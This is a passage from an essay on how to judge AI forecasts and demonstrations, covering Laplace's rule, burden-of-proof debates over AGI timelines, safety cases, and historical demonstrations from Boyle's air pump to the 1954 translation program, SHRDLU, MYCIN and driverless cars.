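The rule also treats every year alike, although far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. If the next 15 years held as much effort as the entire past, counting units of effort instead of years would raise Laplace's answer to nearly 50%. Counting effort also makes the starting date less important. If humanity has, in a sense, been trying to build AGI since civilisation began about 10,000 years ago, counting years would reduce the chance for the next 15 years to 0.15%. But as Karnofsky points out,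 the coming decades would still contain a large share of all the research and computing ever put into the problem.

A more serious problem is that the rule counts only complete success and ignores partial progress. If someone applied it again at the end of 2026, with five more years of failure and ten years left until 2036, the answer would fall from 18.5% to 12.3%. Language models improved enormously in those five years, but the calculation would treat them as years in which nothing happened. Davidson's figures have the same limitation, since he deliberately left such details out. They show what someone could say in 2021 while ignoring nearly everything known about AI, and a forecaster today should not use them as a current estimate.

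Laplace's rule also doesn't account for theory. People have been trying to build perpetual motion machines for roughly 800 years. The rule would give them a 1.8% chance of success in the next 15 years, even though the laws of thermodynamics make success impossible.

### Does the burden fall on the person who expects a trend to break?

On LessWrong, an online forum where many AI forecasters write, people have argued about which side owes the other an explanation. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a dialogue between two contributors, Tsvi and Abram, Tsvi argues that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years. Tsvi worries that people trying to reduce the risks of AI may put too much effort into plans that help only if AGI comes soon. Abram largely agrees with *AI 2027*.

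In a related exchange on the forum, one participant brought up Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Predicting in 1995 that this would continue was in some sense confident, but the participant thought the burden of proof was more on anyone who expected the trend to break.

The other participant replied that Moore's law was always going to end, because transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. They then argued that ten or twenty years ago, a sensible forecast for AGI would have been spread over many decades. Anyone now confident that it will come soon must therefore have changed their mind a great deal, and should be able to say what evidence changed it.

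The participant gave the example of someone who puts 80% on AGI being more than 15 years away and, five years later, puts 50% on it arriving within ten years. Both forecasts refer to the same date. The odds of AGI by then have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, so the evidence must have had a likelihood ratio of at least 4. In practice the ratio must be somewhat higher, because five years have passed without AGI. If 5 of the original 20 percentage points were on AGI arriving in those five years, the remaining odds were 15:80, and the ratio must be about 5.3.

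The first participant felt that they had already given the evidence, which was that AI agents could do almost all of the mental work that humans do, weighted by the time people spend on it, or were only a few doublings away. The doublings are in the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, as measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The other participant asked why success on such tasks meant that anyone was close to the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery.

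The second demand, for a likelihood ratio, is more useful because it applies to anyone whose forecast has changed, or has stayed the same through surprising events. The first demand, about trends, depends on which trend one picks, as a second LessWrong dispute shows.

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, a 2025 post, criticised people who used METR's results to support forecasts of AGI before 2030. By METR's own simple extrapolation, AI would become able to do tasks that take a person a month at some point between late 2028 and early 2031. The author thought that important new ideas take at least a month, and so read the graph as pointing to human-level AI between mid-2030 and 2040. *AI 2027* predicted superintelligence sooner, and its defenders said that AI would speed up AI research and make the line curve upwards. The author replied that this was "no longer a straight-lines-on-graphs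 argument" and that it assumed the point in dispute, that quick trial and error with current methods leads to AGI.

A commenter disagreed, arguing that in about five years, research of exactly that kind had gone from machines that could not talk to machines that could talk, write programs and give advice. People were simply expecting this progress to continue, the commenter said, and the burden of proof was on anyone who rejected that expectation.

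The author and the commenter were each defending a trend, so the rule that the burden is on whoever expects a break gave each of them a reason to make the other argue first. For the author, the trend was the straight line on METR's graph, and a break meant the line curving upwards. The commenter took the trend to be the general improvement of AI, which would break if progress stalled. *AI 2027* was nearly finished before METR's report appeared and did not rely mainly on it, according to its writers who joined the discussion. One of them had felt slightly relieved by the graph, because it suggested a later date than they had expected.

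In 2026 the post's author added a note at the top, "It looks like I was wrong!", and elsewhere conceded a bet about AI progress and called very short timelines more likely than not. This counts in favour of the commenter's forecast, but it does not show that the author should have had the burden of proof in 2025, since a person can reasonably ask for evidence and still turn out to be wrong. Their forecasts would have been much easier to compare if both had given a probability for each of the next ten years.

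### How the stakes move the burden

Walton gives the example of Larry, who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. Larry has no evidence that it is, but he should handle it as though it were, even if he thinks there is a 90% chance that it is empty. Treating a loaded gun as empty could kill someone, and handling an empty one carefully takes little effort.

A simple calculation separates what Larry believes from what he should do. Let *a* be the harm from acting on a claim that turns out to be false, and *b* the cost of failing to act on it if it is true. If the claim has probability *p*, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and not acting has an expected cost of *pb*. So it is better to act when

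$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is roughly the standard in a civil court. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Taken literally, that makes *a* ten times *b*, and a court should convict only if it is more than 91% sure of guilt. If wrongly treating a gun as empty is 10,000 times worse than taking unnecessary care, Larry needs to be more than 99.99% sure that it is empty. People who say that a high-stakes claim has a heavy burden of proof usually mean that this threshold is high. A high threshold is a reason to demand more evidence before acting, but it doesn't make the claim less probable.

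The US patent office does not ordinarily ask inventors for a working model, but it makes an exception for perpetual motion machines. It does so mostly because the claim has a low prior, rather than because the stakes are high. A mistaken patent would do limited harm, perhaps to some investors. But a perpetual motion machine would contradict some of the best-tested laws in physics, so an inventor's written explanation almost certainly contains an error, and testing the machine is easier than finding the error. When Joseph Newman sought a patent for a device that he said put out more energy than it took in, the National Bureau of Standards tested it in 1986 and found that it put out less. Newman lost his appeal in 1989.

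The patent office in effect tells inventors of perpetual motion machines that they have built nothing. That reply is fair because the inventors claim that such a machine can exist, one working machine would prove them right, and a very strong theory counts against them. A critic who says that a chatbot makes mistakes is not in that position. Someone who claims to know how to build AGI is closer to it, although no established law of physics rules out AGI.

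In AI safety, the burden can fall on a developer to show that a system cannot do something. The developer may have to make a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Some safety cases rest on an inability argument, in which the developer claims that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. The developer is then close to claiming that something is impossible, like a critic who says that language models cannot do advanced science, and no number of failed attempts can quite prove such a claim.

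The developer should arguably bear the burden of proof because a mistake could do enormous harm, and because the developer has the model, the staff and the test results. But the developer also has a motive not to look too hard, and finding nothing is weak evidence if the tests could easily have missed the ability. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability before testing, and the tests find nothing. If the tests would catch the ability half the time, the chance that the model has it is still 11%. If they would catch it 95% of the time, the chance falls to 1.2%. Even that is too high if releasing a dangerous model would be a thousand times worse than needlessly holding back a safe one, since the developer would then need to get the chance below about 0.1%. The developer could improve the tests by, for example, giving the model extra tools and training and paying skilled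 people to try to bring the ability out.

Regulators could also let a developer meet the burden in stages while people are already using the system. Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the system's decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

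Laplace's rule gives a rough estimate of the chance of a serious error after each stage. If the first 100 patients produced none, the chance of one with the next patient would be 1 in 102, or about 1%. After 500 patients without a serious error, it would be about 0.2%. This assumes that later patients resemble the earlier ones and that the physicians would notice a mistake. Rare harms could still be missed. If one patient in 1,000 had a severe reaction that a doctor would have foreseen, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500. That may be an acceptable risk for acne creams, particularly as the weekly checks continue, but 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that could kill at the wrong dose.

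## What does a working demonstration prove?

A working demonstration can prove that a task is possible, which refutes the claim that no system could do it. It proves much less about how often the system succeeds, what else it can do and what it costs to run. Even the proof of possibility depends on people agreeing about what they saw.

### One instance is enough, if people accept it

One genuine success shows that a task is possible, but failures can't show that it is impossible, however many there are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* makes the same point with unicorns, noting that failing to see one in a particular place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

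The philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on this asymmetry. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. But in the "Falsifiability" chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he wrote that "a few stray basic statements" (descriptions of particular events) against a theory will hardly persuade scientists to reject it. They need an effect that others can reproduce.

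Popper also noted that defenders of a theory can rescue it from an awkward result by adding a special assumption, changing a definition, or saying that the experimenter was careless or lying. A critic who has said that machines cannot reason can do the same after a successful demonstration, by saying that the system had memorised the answer, that it was not really reasoning, or that the company staged the demonstration.

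Such replies are sometimes correct, and Popper thought physicists were right to distrust reports of occult phenomena. But he wanted any new assumption to make the theory easier to test, and he treated a changed definition as a new theory that needs its own tests. "It memorised the answer" meets his standard because it predicts that the system will fail on new questions. A critic who says "That isn't real reasoning" has to say what would count as real reasoning to meet the same standard. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, observes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that ideas of what counts as intelligence have shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that used to be hard.

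Popper's rule was that people should either accept the result of a repeatable experiment or answer it with a counter-experiment. This assumes they can tell whether somebody has repeated the experiment properly. The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which physicists could not. In the 1960s Joseph Weber built the first gravitational-wave detectors and announced a detection that nobody ever confirmed. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* that the physicists disagreed about whether a good detector should detect anything. If a rival detector found nothing, either there were no waves or the detector was bad. To tell which, they had to know already whether the waves existed, and they had built the detectors to find that out. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* he calls this the experimenter's regress and says the argument can go on for ever.

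When an AI system fails a new test of reasoning, people who already think it can reason tend to blame the test. But there are ways to check whether the test is at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* describes checks such as independent confirmation, or seeing whether the apparatus detects an effect that experimenters already know is there. These checks give good reasons to believe a result, but they don't guarantee it. Someone testing an AI system could give the same test to people who can certainly reason and to a simple program that certainly can't. If the people fail or the program passes, the test is bad.

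### Boyle's witnesses

In the 1660s Robert Boyle had to persuade people of experiments that hardly anyone could see. His air pump sucked the air out of a glass vessel of about 30 quarts. It was very expensive, hard to operate and inclined to leak. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, could trace no more than about seven such pumps in the decade after its invention. (Shapin also wrote a book about the pump with Simon Schaffer.)

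Boyle performed experiments in front of an audience, and for the important ones he named the witnesses and their qualifications. Three mathematicians, including Christopher Wren, watched the experiment that mattered most to him. He compared using several witnesses to a murder trial, where two witnesses can justify a conviction but one cannot. The comparison holds only if the witnesses could have made different mistakes, and three mathematicians watching the same pump might all miss the same leak.

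Boyle also published instructions so that others could repeat the experiments, but five or six years later he had heard of only "one or two engines" that worked. So he relied mostly on what Shapin calls virtual witnessing, describing an experiment in enough detail that readers could picture it and trust that it had happened. He included realistic engravings, including one of a dead mouse in the vessel, and reported leaks and failed experiments, partly to show that he was not hiding anything.

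Boyle left a visible gap on the page between his description of what had happened and his interpretation of it. This helped show which of the two his critics disputed. By Boyle's account, the philosopher Thomas Hobbes attacked his conclusions without denying any of the facts Boyle had reported. Similarly, two people can agree that a language model wrote a correct proof but disagree about whether it reasoned.

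Most people who hear about a new AI system are virtual witnesses too, because they see a video or read the company's report. They can reasonably expect the detail and admissions of failure that Boyle provided, but his reliance on the rank of his witnesses is less worth copying. Nguyen points out that AI has one advantage over air pumps. Researchers can copy code, data and models, so when a builder shares them, others can check a result quickly. But different implementations of the same algorithm can perform quite differently, and researchers often change their minds about which method is best when they try other settings.

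### Experiments and displays

Collins distinguishes an experiment, whose outcome is open, from a display, which the organisers have rehearsed until they are confident of the result. Two of his examples are crashes from 1984.

Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board moved spent nuclear fuel by rail in heavy flasks, and the public worried about accidents. In July 1984 the board crashed a locomotive into a flask at 100 miles per hour, before 2,000 spectators and live on national television. The flask suffered little damage and kept almost all its internal pressure. Collins and Pinch (2002) record in *Crash!* that the board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if people were not convinced by this, "they're not going to be convinced by anything".

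The engineers already had much better evidence than the train crash. In *The Central Electricity Generating Board Flask Test Project*, Blythe, Hart and colleagues describe more than a hundred tests over about four years, along with computer models that predicted how a flask would behave. For the crash, they chose the heaviest locomotive in service and positioned the flask to expose its lid as much as possible. But the peak force in the crash was 29 meganewtons, compared with 75 when they dropped a full-size flask nine metres onto an unyielding surface. Television viewers could not have known that the crash, though more spectacular, was a much easier test. It was easier partly because a locomotive crumples and absorbs energy.

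Nobody cheated, and the drop test is a good reason to believe that the flasks were strong. But the crash added little to what the engineers knew, and it did not show, for example, how a flask would survive a long fire. Collins uses the phrase "distance lends enchantment" to describe the public's reaction to this kind of event. The further people are from the scientific work, the more decisive a result looks to them.

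The display that went wrong took place in California that December. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wanted to show that an additive could reduce fires after air crashes by keeping spilled fuel from forming a mist. Small tests had gone well. The FAA and NASA fitted an old Boeing 720 with remote controls, rehearsed with 14 crewed flights, and filled the tanks with 76,000 pounds of treated fuel. They planned to land the plane on its belly with its wings level, so that steel posts would slice the wings open but leave the cabin intact. Instead, the left wing hit the ground early and the plane swung round. A post went into an engine, and a fireball engulfed the cabin. Firefighters needed more than an hour to put the fire out completely.

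The FAA's *Summary Report--Full-Scale Transport Controlled Impact Demonstration Program* (1987) states that the demonstration "did not perform as planned". According to NASA's *Controlled Impact Demonstration* (2009), the test showed that the fuel was ineffective, and the FAA gave up trying to make airlines use it. Supporters of the fuel additive argued that it had prevented a hotter fire. Nobody could check this, because the organisers had prepared to show a success and had not crashed a second plane in the same way with ordinary fuel.

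The crash did not go as planned, which the supporters could also raise in the additive's defense. But real crashes are unplanned too, and the two agencies judged this one survivable. A single failure could not prove that the additive never works, but the FAA needed it to work in most survivable crashes, and the fireball was serious evidence that it would not.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, argued in a lecture published in 1976 that every new program is an experiment, because researchers learn by building it and watching it run. This is true while the builders don't know what the program will do. But they have usually run it many times before they show it to the public, so a public demonstration is closer to a display than an experiment. The audience seldom hears about the earlier runs that failed.

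Newell and Simon also thought that researchers could learn a lot from a single program, because they could look inside and see why it behaved as it did. That was reasonable for programs written by hand. It is much harder with neural networks because, as Nguyen says, researchers mostly don't understand their inner workings, even though they can inspect every number in them. Researchers therefore have to run a network many times on varied tasks to learn what a programmer might once have learned by reading the code.

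### The Wright brothers

Simon Newcomb, one of America's leading astronomers, argued in 1901 that a machine able to carry even one person through the air at will would need some new metal or new force. One of his reasons was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. In October 1903 he asked how an aeroplane that stayed up only because of its speed could ever stop safely.

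On 17 December 1903 Wilbur and Orville Wright made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in a machine of wood and cloth with a petrol engine. The longest covered 852 feet in 59 seconds. Newcomb's geometry was correct, but it limits how large a machine can be with given materials and engines, and does not rule out a small one. A straight flight of 852 feet was not yet travel at will. The brothers came much closer in October 1905, when one of them flew 24 miles in circles over a field near Dayton, Ohio.

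Few people in Europe believed the Wright brothers had flown. Only five other people had watched the flights in 1903. When reporters came to see the machine in May 1904, the engine gave trouble and they saw no proper flight. After October 1905 the brothers stopped flying for more than two years, and they refused to show the machine to buyers without a contract because they feared others would copy it. In 1906 the Paris edition of the *New York Herald* said they were either "fliers or liars".

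The doubters had some good reasons. The Wright brothers were trying to sell a machine that they would not show, and the best French aviators had managed only short hops. Alberto Santos-Dumont's flight of 220 metres in November 1906 was a sensation in Paris. But people had seen the flights near Dayton, and the doubters could ask them. *Scientific American* mocked the reports in January 1906, then wrote to witnesses and accepted the flights that April.

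On 8 August 1908 Wilbur Wright flew at a racecourse near Le Mans, France. The flight lasted less than two minutes, but he banked and circled with a control that no European pilot had achieved, and leading French sceptics soon conceded. The spectators included rival aviators who knew how hard this was. Wilbur flew repeatedly over the following months, and on 31 December he stayed up for two hours and twenty minutes.

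The flights at Le Mans proved that controlled flight was possible and that the Wrights could do it. They also made the brothers' reports from 1903 and 1905 much easier to believe, though they didn't prove them directly. They did not show whether flying could be safe. In September 1908 Orville crashed near Washington, and his passenger, Thomas Selfridge, became the first person to die in an aeroplane accident. The flights also didn't show whether aeroplanes would ever carry heavy loads, fly in bad weather or be cheap enough for ordinary travel. A spectator who predicted airliners would have been right, but would have needed other evidence to support the prediction, such as how fast engines were improving.

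### From a demonstration to a capability claim

Suppose a company publishes a video of a robot clearing a dinner table. The video doesn't prove on its own that the robot can clear tables in people's homes, because that conclusion depends on several other things being true.

| What has to be true | What might have happened instead | What would help to check |
|---|---|---|
| It happened as shown | The company edited the video or speeded it up | A live or uncut showing |
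| There was no hidden help | Somebody was steering the robot by remote control | Letting outsiders inspect it |
| The company did not pick it from many tries | Nine other attempts ended in broken plates | Announcing the attempts beforehand and reporting them all |
| Others can repeat it | It worked only in one laboratory | Outsiders running the robot themselves |
| It extends to new cases | The robot had practised with that table and those plates | Outsiders choosing the table |
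| It is reliable and cheap enough to use | It breaks a plate a day or costs more than a cleaner | Records from ordinary use |

To prove the existence claim that a robot can clear a table, the company needs only one genuine instance of the robot doing so without hidden help. The Mechanical Turk, a famous eighteenth-century chess-playing machine, had a human player hidden inside. People have also questioned how much some recent AI demonstrations relied on staging or editing. Even an honest video can mislead if the company made many attempts and shows only the best one.

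If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A system that succeeds 20% of the time has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of producing at least one good recording in ten tries. At a 5% success rate, the chance is still 40% in ten tries and 92% in fifty.

Suppose a viewer thinks it equally likely that the robot succeeds 90% of the time and that it succeeds 20% of the time. If the company made ten attempts and published the best one, a good video was almost certain at the 90% rate and 89% likely at the 20% rate. The likelihood ratio is about 1.12, so the viewer's confidence in the higher rate should rise only from 50% to 53%. If the company instead announces a single attempt beforehand and it succeeds, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5, and confidence rises to 82%. Three announced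 successes in a row raise it to 99%, which makes them far better evidence than a polished video of the best of ten attempts, even if they look less impressive.

Counting attempts does not show how well a system does on other tasks if the company chose the task. A robot might be able to do only three out of a hundred household jobs, but do those perfectly every time. The company could demonstrate those three live, twenty times in a row, and the audience would still get the wrong idea of the other 97. Outsiders can avoid this problem by choosing the tasks themselves.

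A benchmark reduces the problem by fixing the tasks in advance and reporting a success rate. Nguyen explains that a high score is evidence of a broader ability only if the system did not train on the test questions and has learned what the test is meant to measure. Small changes in which tasks a benchmark includes can also change which method scores highest.

A system with a low success rate can still be useful if its users can recognise correct answers and discard the rest. If it solves a mathematical problem 20% of the time, a user will need five tries on average. At hypothetical prices of $2 per try and $10 per check, a correct answer costs an average of $60, which is a bargain if an expert would charge $500. For this user, a demonstration that the company picked from ten tries may be a fair guide to the system's value. It would be a poor guide for a passenger in a self-driving car, who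 cannot discard the failed attempts.

A system needs to be far more reliable at each step to complete a long task than a short one. If it gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake spoils the task, it will complete a twenty-step task correctly only about 36% of the time. A system that performs one step convincingly in a demonstration can therefore still fail at most complete tasks.

### Performance and competence

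Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker says on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker may stumble when tired, and a tourist may recite a perfect sentence from a phrasebook. People watching an AI demonstration see only performance and have to infer from it what the system can do.

A system may succeed at a task without having the ability it appears to show. Early in the twentieth century a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A psychologist found that it was reacting to small movements by people who knew the answer, and that it failed when nobody present knew it. Neural networks also find shortcuts. Nguyen describes image classifiers that were much better at recognising cows on grass than on a beach, because they had partly learned to recognise the grass. Such a classifier would do very well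 on photographs of cows in fields, but changing the background would reveal the problem.

A failure can be just as misleading. Rewording a request, allowing more computation or asking the model to criticise its own answer can substantially improve a language model's results without changing the model. So when a critic publishes a question that a model got wrong, this shows only that the model failed when asked in that way, and someone else might get the right answer from the same model.

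Both points are easy to abuse, since a builder can blame every failure on the wording of the question and a critic can call every success shallow. The builder's excuse is worth taking seriously if the builder can write better instructions in advance and show that they work on new questions. The instructions must not give away the solution, because if an expert has to supply ten hints, much of the competence is the expert's. The critic should likewise say in advance which change to the task would make a shallow method fail. If the system still succeeds after that change, the critic should become less confident that the original success was shallow.

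People can also misread a demonstration because they expect an AI system's abilities to go together as they do in humans. Anyone who can solve a research-level problem in mathematics can tell which of two decimals is larger. Nguyen points out that AI systems can solve such problems and still make elementary mistakes, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. An AI system's success at a hard task is therefore weaker evidence that it can do easier ones than a person's success would be. For the same reason, a critic who catches a model in an elementary mistake has learned little about whether it can do the hard task.

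## What followed the famous demonstrations of past AI booms?

Most of the best-known demonstrations of past AI booms were genuine, but the predictions people based on them were often decades too early. A translation program from 1954 and a program from about 1970 that talked about toy blocks never worked outside the small settings their makers had built for them. Expert systems did narrow medical and industrial jobs well, but the market for them collapsed. In 1995 a car steered itself most of the way across the United States, but the general public couldn't hail a driverless car until 25 years later.

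### Translating Russian in 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian entered more than sixty sentences, most of them about organic chemistry, and the machine printed translations such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content." Hutchins says in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that this was probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever received.

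The program had six rules and a dictionary of 250 entries, including word stems and endings. Many entries carried numbered tags that the program used to find clues. The Russian for "major general", for instance, puts "general" first. A tag on the second word made the program check the first for a matching tag and then print the two words in reverse order. Another Russian word can mean either "are constructed" or "line up". The program chose between them by checking the tag on the word before. The linguist Paul Garvin had given "roads" and "houses" one tag and "troops" another.

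This worked because Garvin knew the sentences in advance. They included no questions, negatives or subordinate clauses. No Russian word had more than two possible translations, and the program used only nearby words as clues. Hutchins thinks the program could have translated many more chemistry sentences with a bigger dictionary, as long as they followed the same few patterns. Garvin had written entries and tags specifically for the demonstration to handle the sentences on other subjects.

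Leon Dostert, who directed Georgetown's language institute, warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English one out at the other. But he forecast that "five, perhaps three, years hence" machines might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words, which is about 17 times as many rules as in the demonstration and 80 times as many words. But the number of possible pairs of neighbouring words would grow 6,400-fold, from 62,500 to 400 million. Most pairs cause no trouble, but people would still have to find the ones that do.

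The demonstration attracted money, which was one of Dostert's aims. The Central Intelligence Agency provided about $400,000 over three years, and nearly $1.5 million after that. Georgetown's new research team studied the 1954 tags for a few months, then abandoned them and had to start again. Dostert had called his demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", but the Wright brothers kept improving the design they had flown there.

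The small vocabulary was not the main problem. By 1956, a Soviet group that took up the idea had a prototype with only 952 English words. But the group recorded whether each word was a noun, a verb or an adjective, and kept the dictionary separate from the translation program. Hutchins says this made the system much easier to expand.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the US agencies that funded machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to find out what they were getting for their money. ALPAC (1966) concluded that no machine had produced useful translations of general scientific text without human help, and that none was about to. One system had translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another had turned the cells of different tissues into "cages of different fabrics". When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in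 1962, people had to correct them, which made the process slower and more expensive than ordinary human translation. In one study, people who read uncorrected machine translations of physics papers worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension.

The committee printed eleven sentences from the 1954 system next to these newer samples and called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, considers the comparison unfair because the newer systems had to translate text that nobody had prepared for them. That is a good defence of the newer systems, but it also shows how little the 1954 sentences had revealed about the difficulty of translating ordinary text.

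The report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the report might give machine translation "the wilted elegance of a pressed flower". According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the National Science Foundation paid the subject no further attention until 1985. Hutchins thinks people sometimes exaggerate the report's effect. The Georgetown project had received no funding since 1963, and other American projects continued into the 1970s.

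Many people concluded that machine translation was hopeless, which proved as wrong as Dostert's forecast. ALPAC had not gone that far. It quoted Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at MIT and was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, though nobody could say when. Free and reasonably useful translation of ordinary web pages became common in the 2000s, about fifty years after the demonstration. By then the programs learned from huge collections of translated text instead of relying on a linguist's tags.

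### SHRDLU and the toy blocks

Terry Winograd (1973) thought machine translation had failed because researchers treated it as a matter of rearranging words, when it required attention to meaning. As a graduate student at MIT between 1968 and 1970, he wrote SHRDLU, a program that could connect words to things because it had a tiny simulated world of coloured blocks, pyramids and a box. If a user typed an instruction to find a block taller than the one the program was holding and put it into the box, SHRDLU would work out what "it" meant. It could also explain why it had moved something earlier, and it could build a "steeple" after a user defined one as two green cubes and a pyramid.

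About fifty words could describe everything in SHRDLU's world, and the program had complete information about every object. In strategy+business' *Siri, Who Is Terry Winograd?* (2017), Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, makes the usual complaint about demonstrations: "you assume it can do a lot more, but it doesn't". Winograd told the magazine that the objection to SHRDLU's narrowness was "a perfectly legitimate critique".

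He had already gone further in his *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991). He said he had worked through the famous conversation "line by line", and that SHRDLU had only "some probability" of answering a question from outside it. Nobody tried to turn SHRDLU into something other people could use to move blocks around, because the pressure was for "something you could demo". He thought AI had suffered a lot from this, and compared some of its demonstrations to Potemkin villages.

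Winograd's supervisors, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, were more hopeful. They called such settings micro-worlds, and believed that a computer with enough memory and processing power could understand many of them. In 1967, before Winograd had written SHRDLU, Minsky published a prediction that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". People sometimes connect this prediction with SHRDLU, but the program can't have been his evidence for it.

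Winograd's next big project, a language for representing knowledge, went badly, partly because the computers of the 1970s were too weak for it. In 1986 he and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister, published a book arguing that nobody can build machines that behave intelligently. Winograd had become one of AI's severest critics, and because he had been one of its most admired builders, nobody could object that he had built nothing himself.

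ChatGPT, which could converse about almost any subject, appeared in 2022, about fifty years after SHRDLU. Its makers trained it on enormous amounts of text instead of joining up micro-worlds. Minsky and Papert's approach now looks obviously mistaken, but *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, an essay about how the program must have looked to its developers, argues that this was not obvious at the time. That seems fair, because SHRDLU handled pronouns, definitions and questions about its own past actions, and a reasonable person in 1970 could have thought that these were the hard part of language.

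### MYCIN and XCON

In the 1970s and 1980s, many researchers turned to expert systems, which apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules collected from specialists. MYCIN, developed at Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its developers tested it much more carefully than anyone had tested SHRDLU.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, compared MYCIN's recommendations for ten cases of meningitis with those of nine human prescribers. Eight specialists judged the recommendations without knowing which were MYCIN's. In an earlier study by the developers, the judges did know. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, an edited version of the 1979 paper, explains that the earlier results were hard to interpret because the judges disagreed about the best treatment and might have been biased.

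The judges found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford faculty members among the prescribers. With eight judges each rating ten cases, MYCIN received 52 favourable judgements out of 80, and the highest-rated faculty member received 50. That difference is far too small to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists, but the study is good evidence that it was about as good as they were at choosing drugs for meningitis.

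Even so, doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Hospitals kept few records that a program could read, so doctors would have had to type answers to a long series of questions at a terminal. It was also unclear who would be responsible if the advice harmed a patient. Yu and colleagues had measured the quality of the advice, which did not address either problem.

XCON, also known as R1, did go into everyday use at the Digital Equipment Corporation, which relied on it from 1980 to work out which components each customer's computer needed. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, quotes a textbook estimate that by 1986 the program was saving the company $40 million a year. Hundreds of firms entered the AI industry, which grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

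XCON was a poor guide to what other buyers could expect. According to the same textbook, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and saved about $10 million a year, or $100,000 per system. XCON alone saved four times as much as all of DuPont's systems. A manager who read about XCON and ordered an expert system was likely to be disappointed, even if the system worked.

The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s, and many of the companies in it closed. Many expert systems ran on expensive specialised computers, whose sales fell sharply from 1987 as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. The systems were also expensive to maintain, because somebody had to revise the rules whenever products or practices changed, and they could fail badly on cases the rules did not cover.

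At a panel discussion in 1984, before the collapse, the AI scientist Drew McDermott spoke of "deep unease" among experienced colleagues and warned of an "AI winter" if expectations stayed too high. The same year, an article in *Fortune* said that expert systems were likely to improve on human experts in very few uses, all of them very specialised. Muehlhauser thinks the boom was mainly about such narrow commercial products, and that few people then expected human-level AI soon. The collapse is therefore better evidence that people overestimated a market than that they overestimated how soon machines would match people.

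### Driverless cars

In July 1995 Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh to San Diego, mostly on highways, in a minivan that steered itself for about 98% of the 2,850 miles. A computer turned the wheel using images from a camera pointed at the road. The two researchers worked the accelerator and the brake, and steered for the remaining 50 miles or so.

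The US military's research agency, DARPA, later organised races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the best vehicle covered just over 7 miles of a desert course of about 140 miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six completed a course through a mock town with other traffic. Google hired some of the leading engineers from these races and in 2009 started its own project, which became the company Waymo.

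In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to experience a self-driving car within five years. He was right in a narrow sense. In 2017 Waymo began giving rides to selected members of the public near Phoenix, Arizona, usually with an employee in the driver's seat. It started charging for rides in 2018 and opened a driverless service to the general public there in October 2020. In February 2026 Waymo said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas.

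Most of those 25 years went into handling rare events. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths for every 100 million miles they drive. If a car's true death rate per mile is *r*, the probability that it drives *m* miles without a death is about

$$e^{-rm}$$

For a car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver, this probability falls to 5% after about 250 million miles. Showing that a driverless car was safer than that by counting deaths alone would therefore take about 250 million miles without a death, or some 88,000 trips like the one in 1995. One successful trip could reveal almost nothing about events this rare. Engineers can learn sooner from minor crashes and near misses, which are much more common.

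### What people could have checked at the time

The translation program was built for a small set of sentences and SHRDLU for a tiny world, so attempts to extend them failed. The minivan had to handle bends, shadows and worn lane markings that nobody had arranged for it. Its makers also published how much of the trip they had steered themselves, so people could see how far it was from driving alone. Later engineers replaced most of its technology, but they worked on the same problem, on real roads, and could measure their progress in miles.

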